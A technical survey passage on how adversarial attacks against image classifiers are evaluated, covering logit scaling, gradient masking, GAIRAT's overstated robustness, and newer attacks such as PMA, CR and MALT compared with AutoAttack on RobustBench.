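Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and *T* is about 1. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it takes the gradient. The loss is computed as if the margin were 1, whatever the network's real margin is. In the two-class case, the true class then has probability 0.73, which is far from the values where rounding causes problems.

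With MIFPE, 100 steps of PGD lower the level-sets network's score to 40.06%, slightly below its AutoAttack score. On the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and Xu tested under the ℓ∞ norm, MIFPE gave scores 0.9 to 7.6 points lower than cross-entropy did with the same number of steps. Yu and Xu plotted the margins of two of these networks. The margins stay below 10 in the one trained with the widely used method TRADES, and below 1 in the one trained with hypersphere embedding. Both are far below the point where 32-bit probabilities round to 1, so the lower scores on the 18 networks need a different explanation, at least in part.

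### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the predictions nor the DLR loss, but it does change cross-entropy. Since 1 − *p_y* is the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, its gradient can also be written as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's probability. The earlier cat picture had logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog", 2.1 for "deer" and 1.1 for "frog". The table shows how the weight is divided among these three wrong classes at different scales, leaving out the other six.

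| Logits multiplied by | Probability of "cat" | Dog | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 55.8% | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 (MIFPE's choice, with *T* = 1) | 72.0% | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The first network has small logits, so the attack pushes towards all three classes at once and makes slow progress towards any of them. On the second network, which has large logits, the attack pushes directly towards "dog". If "dog" is the easiest class to reach, the second network will look less robust than the first, even though the two make identical predictions on every image.

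*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The accuracy measured by PGD changed markedly, while a version of PGD that ignores scale gave stable results. Training methods can change the scale of the logits as a side effect, so a new method may score higher under PGD for this reason even if its designers didn't intend it.

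This probably accounts for much of MIFPE's success on ordinary networks. Yu and Xu attribute that success to rounding errors that remain even at small margins. But when they repeated their attack on the TRADES network in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, the PGD score hardly changed. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the score should have fallen if they were the main cause. The division of the pull fits the results better, since the hypersphere-embedding network, which has the smallest logits, shows the largest drop of the 18 networks, from 61.43% with cross-entropy to 53.85% with MIFPE.

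Yu and Xu also tracked the margin on images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, it fell quickly to just above zero and stayed there. The cross-entropy formula is consistent with this. Suppose an attack has cut the cat picture's gap to "dog" to 0.1, while "deer" and "frog" are as far away as before. Those two classes still get 17% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient, although a small further move towards "dog" would be enough to change the prediction. MIFPE multiplies the logits by ten at that point, which reduces the weight on "deer" and "frog" to almost zero.

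In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compare the gradients of several losses. They argue that untargeted cross-entropy explores many directions but has trouble concentrating on one, while targeted cross-entropy concentrates on one direction but has trouble exploring others. They try to combine the two in their probability margin loss.

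### Unequal gradients within the margin

An attack can avoid probabilities by maximising the margin *z*_max − *z_y* directly, where *z*_max is the largest wrong-class logit. The gradient is again a sum of two terms, ∇*z*_max and −∇*z_y*. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where one term is much larger than the other and points in the opposite direction.

Their illustration has a single input value, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the true class's logit steeply and the wrong class's logit slightly. Say the slopes are +3 for −*z_y* and −1 for *z*_max. The attack follows their sum, +2, so it moves right and ends at +2, where the true class's logit has levelled off and is still the larger one. If the attack had followed *z*_max alone, it would have moved left and succeeded at −2, where the wrong class's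 logit is larger than the true class's.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance in a real network by taking the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and sorting them by which term is larger. They add up the size of the margin gradient over each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio suggests that an attack may have missed adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure how much the attack has missed. They report that one defence, MART, has a higher ratio than two others that turn out to be 11 and 34 points less robust.

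The margin decomposition attack begins each run by following only one term of the margin. This term alternates between runs, starting with −*z_y* in the first and *z*_max in the second. In a run of 100 steps, this stage takes the first 20. The other 80 steps continue from where it ended and follow the full margin. In both stages, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives five of them, with robust accuracy in per cent.

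| Training method | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 52.74 | 52.54 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.45 |

The first three rank well ahead of the other two under PGD but last under AutoAttack. All three use label smoothing, which trains a network towards a target such as "mostly cat, and a little of everything else" instead of "cat". This evens out the wrong classes' logits. Ma and colleagues suspect that it also shrinks those logits' gradients, so that −∇*z_y* dominates.

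To check this, they trained the same architecture with and without smoothing. With standard adversarial training, smoothing raised the PGD score from 45.32% to 51.15%, while the score under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%. A researcher relying on PGD would have reported a gain of nearly 6 points even though robustness had not improved. With ordinary training, smoothing raised the PGD score from zero to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still found an adversarial example for every image.

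### Local maxima and wrong targets

Even an accurate gradient only describes how the loss changes very close to the current image. A network built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, divides the space of images into an enormous number of regions. The logits are linear functions of the pixels within each region, but the gradient in one region doesn't describe the next. A search can therefore reach a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere within ε.

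Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used this structure for a different kind of search. The smallest change that alters the prediction can be found efficiently within a single piece, so their attack solves that problem in one piece, samples points near the best solution, and moves on to the pieces where those points lie, visiting 400 or 500 pieces per run. The attack found adversarial examples, in some cases many, that PGD and two other established attacks had missed. The clearest cases involved the ℓ2 norm and networks trained against ℓ∞ changes or for provable robustness, so they are weaker evidence about the main leaderboard tracks.

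The usual remedy for local maxima is to restart from another random point. If each run succeeds on a vulnerable image with probability *q*, and runs are independent, then *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 5%, five runs all miss the example 77% of the time, and 20 runs all miss it 36% of the time. Restarts don't help if *q* is zero or close to it. In Pan and colleagues' test with 100 random seeds, AutoAttack failed every time on ten of 18 vulnerable images, which suggests that changing the search method often helps more than adding restarts.

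An untargeted attack mostly moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, and that class may have no adversarial example within ε even when the third or fourth closest does. Aiming at several wrong classes in turn can find these examples. In Ma and colleagues' tests, replacing untargeted DLR with a version that tries each target lowered the TRADES network's score from 53.66% to 52.53% and the adversarial-interpolation network's from 52.87% to 37.53%. Trying more targets does not make up for an unsuitable search, however. An attack that tried every target with the plain margin loss and a small fixed step still left the adversarial-interpolation network's score at 66.30%.

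More recent measurements show how much these settings matter on current networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran APGD for 100 steps, changing only the loss. The networks below are WideResNets trained with synthetic images, and ε is 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy start, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
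|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.70% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.28% |

The gap between the first and last columns is about 3 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 and 6 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, as one would expect if cross-entropy pushes the input toward too many wrong classes at once. The fourth column is perhaps more surprising. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop begins, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed only the loss used for that gradient, from DLR to cross-entropy. This lowered the first network's score by 0.56 points, so the result depends noticeably on where the search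 starts. On that network, the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds and the mixed attack took 276.

The two CIFAR-10 networks keep their order in every column, but the gap between them ranges from 3.20 points with cross-entropy to 3.44 with targeted DLR. A change of 0.24 points would be enough to swap many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

An attack's loss curve and gradient directions may not reveal whether its search failed. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of several small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Average loss curves and gradient directions looked much the same in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The step at which the prediction first changed separated them better. These networks are much smaller than those on leaderboards, but the finding is a reason not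 to treat a smooth, levelled-off loss curve as proof that the search succeeded.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms that follow from a defence's design: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which randomness changes from run to run; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which a very long computation makes unusable. RobustBench's three entry rules exclude the plainest cases of each. A later section covers the defences that collapsed once attackers worked around the masking.

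Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, the sign behind AutoAttack's warning about Square.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation size still fails on some images. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed.
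- Random sampling within ε, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger ε does not give the attack much more success.

The level-sets network would show the last sign clearly under PGD with cross-entropy. If the gradient is zero, the attack changes the input only by the random offset at the start, however large ε is.

The absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that an attack has worked, although the presence of any one is good evidence that it has failed. Many researchers came to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned they might not. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random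 noise, but Ma and colleagues' label-smoothing experiment shows the same problem in a deterministic network. Its accuracy was 59.10% under a one-step attack and 51.15% under PGD. PGD was the stronger attack, as expected of a sound model, but it still overstated robustness by at least 6.6 points.

### GAIRAT: a gain that depended on the attack

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, is a useful case because its gradients look normal and it breaks none of the leaderboard's rules. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit adversarial examples of every training image. They propose to concentrate on images close to the boundary between classes. To estimate how close an image is, they count the PGD steps κ needed to make the network misclassify it,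 up to a maximum of *K*, and weight its loss by

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and *K* = 10, an image has a weight of almost 1 if the network already misclassifies it, 0.5 if PGD succeeds after five steps, and about 0.00005 if PGD still fails after all ten. The images that are hardest for PGD to attack therefore have almost no influence on training.

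On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised a WideResNet-32-10's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% for the best copy of the network saved during training, and from 46.73% to 53.76% for the last copy. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stronger PGD attack with five random starts of 40 steps each. It lowered the accuracy of the best GAIRAT network by 2.2 points and that of the network trained with ordinary adversarial training by 0.7, an early hint that the 20-step attack had missed more adversarial examples on GAIRAT. They acknowledged that their method, trained on PGD, could not do equally well against all attacks.

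In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) changed PGD only by multiplying the logits by a constant α before computing the loss. With α = 10, a GAIRAT network kept only 43.89% accuracy, about 10 points below the published 53.76% and also below the 46.73% of ordinary adversarial training. The same scaling made the attack weaker on a network trained with ordinary adversarial training. Running PGD for more steps changed little, so a researcher who varied only the number of steps would have missed the overestimate.

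Hitaj and colleagues blame the reweighting, which biases the network towards certain images. The formula for the pull of each wrong class suggests how this could help against PGD. If the network has little reason to become confident about most of its training images, its logits may end up close together, and PGD with cross-entropy then pushes towards many wrong classes at once. Multiplying the logits by ten concentrates the push on the wrong classes with the highest logits.

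The 10-point drop should be interpreted with caution, since 53.76% comes from the original paper and 43.89% from a network that Hitaj and colleagues trained themselves. They did not run AutoAttack on that network, so its accuracy might be lower still. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with α between 0.1 and 100 and confirmed that GAIRAT's accuracy tends to fall as α rises. For the method proposed in that paper, however, AutoAttack gave a lower score than logit scaling, so logit scaling cannot replace the full AutoAttack ensemble.

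GAIRAT's leaderboard score is 59.64%, higher than any of these PGD figures. A stronger attack cannot raise a network's score. The leaderboard score is higher because it belongs to a different network, which Zhang and colleagues describe on their code page as a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional images. They used the data and training method of an earlier entry, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness", and added GAIRAT's weights. The difference between the leaderboard score and a PGD figure therefore does not measure overestimation.

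The fairer comparison is with that earlier entry, which has the same architecture and ranks one place lower on RobustBench, at 59.53%. Reweighting therefore appears to add only 0.11 points under AutoAttack, compared with nearly 6 under PGD in the original paper. Even that gain is doubtful, because RobustBench tests the GAIRAT entry at ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is slightly larger. The earlier network loses about 30 points between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255, an average of 3.8 for each 1/255. At that rate, the smaller ε would raise the GAIRAT entry's score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the earlier entry would probably rank higher if both were tested at the same ε.

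## Stronger attacks and how far they lower the scores

PGD overstated the robustness of GAIRAT and the label-smoothed networks by several points. RobustBench instead ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so its scores are too high only to the extent that AutoAttack misses adversarial examples. Several research groups have designed attacks to find these examples. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the attacks usually break about one extra test image in every thousand.

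### The Probability Margin Attack

Cross-entropy rises whenever the true class's probability falls, even if no single wrong class becomes more probable than the true one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one picture, both within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| | True class | Most probable wrong class | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
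| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.100 | correct |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | 0.227 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would keep version 1, although the network still classifies it correctly. The probability margin puts the two versions in the right order. Xie and colleagues use it as the loss in their Probability Margin Attack, or PMA:

$$L_{\text{pm}} = p_{\max} - p_y$$

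Here *p*_max is the largest probability of any wrong class, so the loss is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. The same is true of the logit margin, *z*_max − *z_y*, but the two losses have different gradients. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{pm}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

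The term −log *p_y* is untargeted cross-entropy, and log *p*_max is cross-entropy aimed at the strongest wrong class. Their unweighted sum is the logit margin. PMA's loss combines the same two terms but weights each by a probability that changes during the attack.

Far from the boundary between classes, the untargeted term has the larger weight, *p_y*, and spreads some of the push over several wrong classes. As *p*_max approaches *p_y*, the push concentrates on the most likely wrong class, because the weight on every other wrong class *i*, *p_i*(*p_y* − *p*_max), shrinks to zero.

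In the earlier cat picture, the probability margin puts 95% of the weight on "dog", compared with 77% under cross-entropy. Once an attack has cut the logit gap between "cat" and "dog" to 0.1, the probability margin puts less than 1% of the weight on "deer" and "frog" together, compared with 17% under cross-entropy.

The new loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so its gradient would vanish, as cross-entropy's does, on a network with margins as large as the level-sets network's. Xie and colleagues tested the loss on highly ranked adversarially trained models, where this problem is unlikely.

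PMA uses the two-stage search and shrinking step size of the margin decomposition attack, but with probabilities in place of logits. The first 25 of its 100 steps use only −*p_y* (or *p*_max in a second run), and the other 75 use the full loss. Xie and colleagues found that one long run worked better than several short ones. Splitting the 100 steps across five restarts raised one WideResNet-28-10's score from 67.72% to 68.18%.

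The table shows robust accuracy for three of their models as the attack improves.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | ImageNet, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 70.31% | 48.19% | 59.47% |
| PGD with logit margin | 68.22% | 43.90% | 59.31% |
| PGD with probability margin | 68.10% | 43.66% | 57.97% |
| PMA | 67.33% | 42.83% | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 42.68% | 57.26% |
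| PMA and targeted APGD | 67.20% | 42.63% | 57.20% |

Changing the loss from the logit margin to the probability margin helps most on ImageNet, where it lowers the score by 1.34 points. On the two smaller datasets, the two-stage search contributes more than the new loss does. (The AutoAttack score for Swin-L is about 2 points below the leaderboard's. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is also lower, so Xie and colleagues probably used different images or resized them differently. Only comparisons within their own tables are safe.)

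### How far PMA lowers the scores

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models. PMA alone gave a lower score than AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models and the same score on a third. On the other 26, its score was 0.01 to 0.37 points higher. These results are close to AutoAttack's for a single run of 100 steps, but PMA alone would not have lowered the leaderboard's scores much.

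Combining PMA with targeted APGD, the strongest part of AutoAttack, gave a lower score than AutoAttack on all 29 models. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 points, with a median of 0.05. The largest drop was on a mixed classifier, which combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one.

To see how much further the scores could fall, Xie and colleagues added 16 attacks to PMA one at a time on ten CIFAR-10 models. Under the full set, the nine ordinary models scored 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack, and the mixed classifier scored 0.99 points lower. On the nine ordinary models, adding more attacks of the same general kind soon made little difference. The last 12 together lowered no score by more than 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000.

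The choice of images can affect measured robustness far more than the choice between strong attacks. Xie and colleagues also attacked the top five ImageNet models on a million captioned photographs from the web. These photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. By this measure, robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19%. Many of the photographs probably show nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes, so the low figures are not comparable with leaderboard scores.

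On a random 10,000 of the web photographs, scores under PMA were 0.10 to 0.76 points higher than under AutoAttack, and scores under PGD with cross-entropy were 3.5 to 12.8 points higher. A weak attack may therefore overstate robustness even more on unfamiliar images.

### The Constraint Relaxation attack

PGD pulls the perturbation back within ε after every step. This can keep it from reaching an adversarial example inside the limit if the path along which the loss increases passes outside. Pan and colleagues' Constraint Relaxation (CR) attack therefore lets the perturbation exceed ε for part of the search, then brings it back within the limit.

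CR begins with an ordinary PGD run and ranks the wrong classes by their probabilities at the point PGD reaches, whereas AutoAttack's targeted attacks rank them on the original image. CR then targets the most probable wrong class. It restarts from the original image and takes up to 150 steps, each raising the target's logit relative to the true class's. If this fails, it tries the next most probable class.

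The 150 steps form five cycles of 30. A number α serves both as the step size and as the amount by which the limit changes. It is ε/2 in the first cycle and halves at the start of each later one. The limit within a cycle is

$$\varepsilon' = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \alpha & \text{for steps 0 to 9} \\ \varepsilon - \alpha & \text{for step 20} \\ \varepsilon & \text{for all other steps} \end{cases}$$

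For CIFAR-10, where ε is 8/255, this gives the following limits in units of 1/255.

| Cycle | α | Steps 0–9 | Steps 10–19 | Step 20 | Steps 21–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.75 | 8 |

The tight limit at step 20 acts as a partial restart, because it pulls the perturbation away from the edge of the allowed set. After every step, CR makes a copy of the image, cuts the copy's perturbation back to ε and checks whether the network misclassifies the copy. CR counts only these copies, so every adversarial example it reports stays within the original limit.

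Pan and colleagues justify the wider limit by the volume it adds to the search. In the first cycle on CIFAR-10, the volume grows by a factor of 1.5^3072. This argument is weak because all the added volume lies outside ε and cannot contain a valid adversarial example.

Their experiment without relaxation is more convincing. When they fixed the limit at ε and changed nothing else, the scores of six leading CIFAR models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points. The attack then matched AutoAttack on one model and was 0.02 to 0.09 points weaker on the other five, so CR's advantage on these models comes from relaxing the limit. But the benefit depends on the rest of the attack. When Pan and colleagues built relaxation into AutoAttack's APGD, the scores of two networks fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points.

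### How far CR lowers the scores

CR gave a lower score than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models from three ℓ∞ tracks. Bunzel counted 166 models on those tracks in July 2026, so this is one of the broadest checks of the leaderboard. The medians and ranges below come from the 50 models for which Pan and colleagues print individual scores. A negative drop means that CR was weaker than AutoAttack.

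| Track | Models on which CR scored lower | Models with printed scores | Median drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 60 | 30 | 0.095 | −0.03 to 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 of 30 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.35 |
| ImageNet | 13 of 15 | 5 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| All | 95 of 105 | 50 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.71 |

Only three of the 50 models lost more than 0.26 points. Two are mixed classifiers by Bai and colleagues, which lost 0.71 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on CIFAR-100. The third, GAIRAT, fell by 0.52 points, from 59.64% to 59.12%. This drop is nearly five times its lead over the otherwise similar network it built on.

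CR was weaker than AutoAttack on three of the 50 models. Robust accuracy under CR was 0.03 points higher than under AutoAttack for a 2021 CIFAR-10 network by Huang and colleagues, 0.06 points higher for an ImageNet MeanSparse model, and 0.02 points higher for the ImageNet ConvNeXt-L that RobustBench lists as Liu 2023.

For nine of the CIFAR-10 models, an earlier outside evaluation had found a score slightly below AutoAttack's. CR lowered all nine scores further, by 0.01 to 0.13 points. RobustBench's "best known" column does not yet include these results, so a "best known" score may be higher than the lowest in the literature. Pan and colleagues measured 73.59% for the CIFAR-10 leader in 2025, but the leaderboard still listed 73.71% in April 2026.

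### Repeating AutoAttack on the images it missed

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop on 95 of 105 models. A drop of 0.09 points is only nine CIFAR-10 images, but AutoAttack's scores vary much less than that between runs, and CR's scores are averages over three runs.

Pan and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing which images each attack broke on two CIFAR-10 networks, both of them WideResNet-28-10s.

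| Test images | Network by Cui and colleagues | Network by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified under both attacks | 3,227 | 3,264 |
| Misclassified only under CR | 18 | 15 |
| Misclassified only under AutoAttack | 0 | 5 |
| Classified correctly under both | 6,755 | 6,716 |

Pan and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with 100 seeds on the 18 images that only CR broke on the first network, and it failed on ten of them in every run. If an attack fails in 100 independent runs, its chance of success in one run is probably below 3%, since at 3% it would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

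AutoAttack's success rate averaged 12.56% over all 18 images, so one more run would break only two or three of them. Many repeats could recover at most about 0.08 points of the 0.18-point difference between the attacks on this network, by breaking eight of the images. The remaining 0.10 points come from the other ten, which AutoAttack almost never breaks, even over many runs.

The test combines CR and AutoAttack on only one network, the one by Wang and colleagues. AutoAttack broke five images that CR missed, so together they lower the score to 67.16%, compared with 67.21% for CR alone and 67.31% for AutoAttack alone.

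### Better targets

On datasets with many classes, AutoAttack's targeted attacks may miss the easiest target. They try only the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits, but a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach if its logit can rise quickly. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) choose targets using a distance estimate like FAB's, which divides the gap between two logits by how fast a change to the image can close it. Suppose "fox" trails the true class by 2 logits and can close the gap by 1 per unit of change, while "basket" trails by 6 but can close it by 4. "Fox" needs 2 units of change and "basket" only 1.5, so "basket" is the better target despite its lower logit.

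MALT computes this estimate for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs APGD with DLR on the nine closest. In two ImageNet examples that AutoAttack had missed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier under the ℓ2 norm and approximate for a neural network under ℓ∞, but Melamed and colleagues found that gradients change little enough within ε for it to work.

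MALT gave scores 0.02 to 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack on five ImageNet models, a difference of one to three images, and 0.01 to 0.07 points lower on three CIFAR-100 models. On a fourth CIFAR-100 model, the two attacks gave the same score. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. Extending the estimate to all 1,000 ImageNet classes did not change the score of one Swin-L, so the choice of target probably no longer limits the attack on that model.

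CR lowers the scores of three of the four CIFAR-100 models by 0.08 to 0.12 points more than MALT does, but it lowers the fourth model's score by 0.06 points less. CR's scores are therefore not always the lowest possible either.

### Better starting points and losses

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced an attack that adapts the starting directions of its search to the model instead of drawing them at random. Adaptive Auto Attack also uses statistics gathered during the run to discard images that look too hard to break. It gave lower scores than earlier methods with about a tenth of the iterations, and won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

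Adapted starting directions alone lowered scores under PGD by 0.42 to 1.04 points on three defences. On feature scattering, a defence whose robustness PGD badly overestimates, they lowered the score by 14.90 points, from 52.98% to 38.08%. Starting directions therefore matter most where the gradients near the original image are misleading. The attack seems to need more than a very short run. When Xie and colleagues allowed it only 100 steps, it left the scores of five ordinary CIFAR-10 models 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than PMA did.

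LAFEAT, from 2021, strengthens PGD in another way, by using the network's intermediate layers as well as its final logits.

In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity improved their APGD variant, which starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR, by adding a short opening phase. At each of the first few steps, the attack pushes the image away from the class the model ranks tenth. Once the tenth-ranked classes stop changing much, the attack switches to ordinary untargeted DLR.

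The main benefit of this version is speed. It lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD lowered it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. On a WideResNet-70-16, the scores were 70.74% with the new version and 70.73% with targeted APGD. Combining the two attacks gave 67.25% and 70.65%, slightly below the leaderboard scores of 67.31% and 70.69%.

Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), aims to maximise the same probability margin as PMA. They argue that maximising it directly tends to leave the search at a local maximum, so SDM works in five stages. The first lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage maximises the margin divided by a term that also pushes down one of the leading classes, starting with the second-ranked class and ending with the fifth, to leave more probability for the strongest wrong class.

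The evidence for replacing AutoAttack with SDM is mixed. On eight ResNet-34s that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, SDM alone was stronger than AutoAttack on two and weaker on six. When they replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by 0.25 to 0.54 points on all eight models.

These drops are larger than most of those on leaderboard models, but the networks are smaller and the training methods older, so the drops do not show that the top RobustBench scores are half a point too high. Liu and colleagues compare the two attacks on only one leaderboard model, the ImageNet leader. SDM left 29.69% of images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 29.48%, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the leaderboard's limit for ImageNet.

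### What the newer attacks cost

Most of these attacks need far less computation than AutoAttack. The table compares them on the measure each research group reported. A pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

| Attack | Model and measure | New attack | AutoAttack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | CIFAR-10 leader, average passes per image | 173 | 7,241 | 42 |
| SDM | ImageNet leader at 8/255, hours | 3.12 | 111.92 | 36 |
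| PMA | ImageNet Swin-B, seconds | 718 | 22,328 | 31 |
| MALT | any model, maximum passes per image | 1,900 | 9,727 | 5 |

Pan and colleagues found that AutoAttack needed, on average across all 105 models, 38.3 times as many forward passes and 15.9 times as many backward passes as CR. If running time is proportional to the number of passes, CR would need between two and five hours for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, compared with 114.6 hours for AutoAttack.

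MALT's speed-up over AutoAttack depends on how many images the model still classifies correctly under attack. Melamed and colleagues measured an average factor of about 5 on ImageNet but 3.5 on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower and AutoAttack can stop early on more images. PMA combined with targeted APGD takes about a quarter of AutoAttack's time. It takes much longer than PMA alone, but it is the version that produced lower scores than AutoAttack on all 29 models.

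CR saves computation partly by stopping early. After its first attempt on an image, it tries again only if the margin loss came within 0.05 of success. On robust models, most images never come that close, and AutoAttack uses most of its computation on them.

All the newer attacks in the table also omit Square's random search. This makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained models, but an evaluator who replaced AutoAttack with CR or PMA would lose Square's protection against misleading gradients and the warning it provides. The attacks that need less compute are better suited to checking models during development or rechecking a finished AutoAttack evaluation.

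### Different code for the same attack

Comparisons between attacks are reliable only if each program runs its attack properly. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues checked this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. They limited each implementation to 2,000 passes per image and ran it on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, including undefended ones.

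They judged each attack over a range of perturbation sizes. For every image they recorded the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and treated these records as the results of one ideal attack. An attack's score against a model is then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation size at which the ideal attack breaks every image. *A* is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size for the attack in question, and *A*\* is the same area for the ideal attack. Suppose ρ is 90% and ε₀ is 10, so that ρε₀ is 9. If the ideal attack's area is 3 and another attack's is 3.6, the other attack scores 5.4/6, or 90%.

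The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. The table gives average optimality for APGD.

| Dataset and norm | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original code, 97.5% | ART library, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library, 95.9% | original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library, 97.0% | original code, 39.1% |

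ART runs APGD from five starting points by default, while the original code uses one. Under a fixed budget, the extra restarts use up passes that could otherwise go to trying smaller perturbations. For the difference on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues point to the loss, which is cross-entropy in the original code and DLR in AdvLib. The loss probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because switching between these two losses changed APGD's scores by only a few points in tests by Xie and colleagues and by Al-Najjar and Jelasity.

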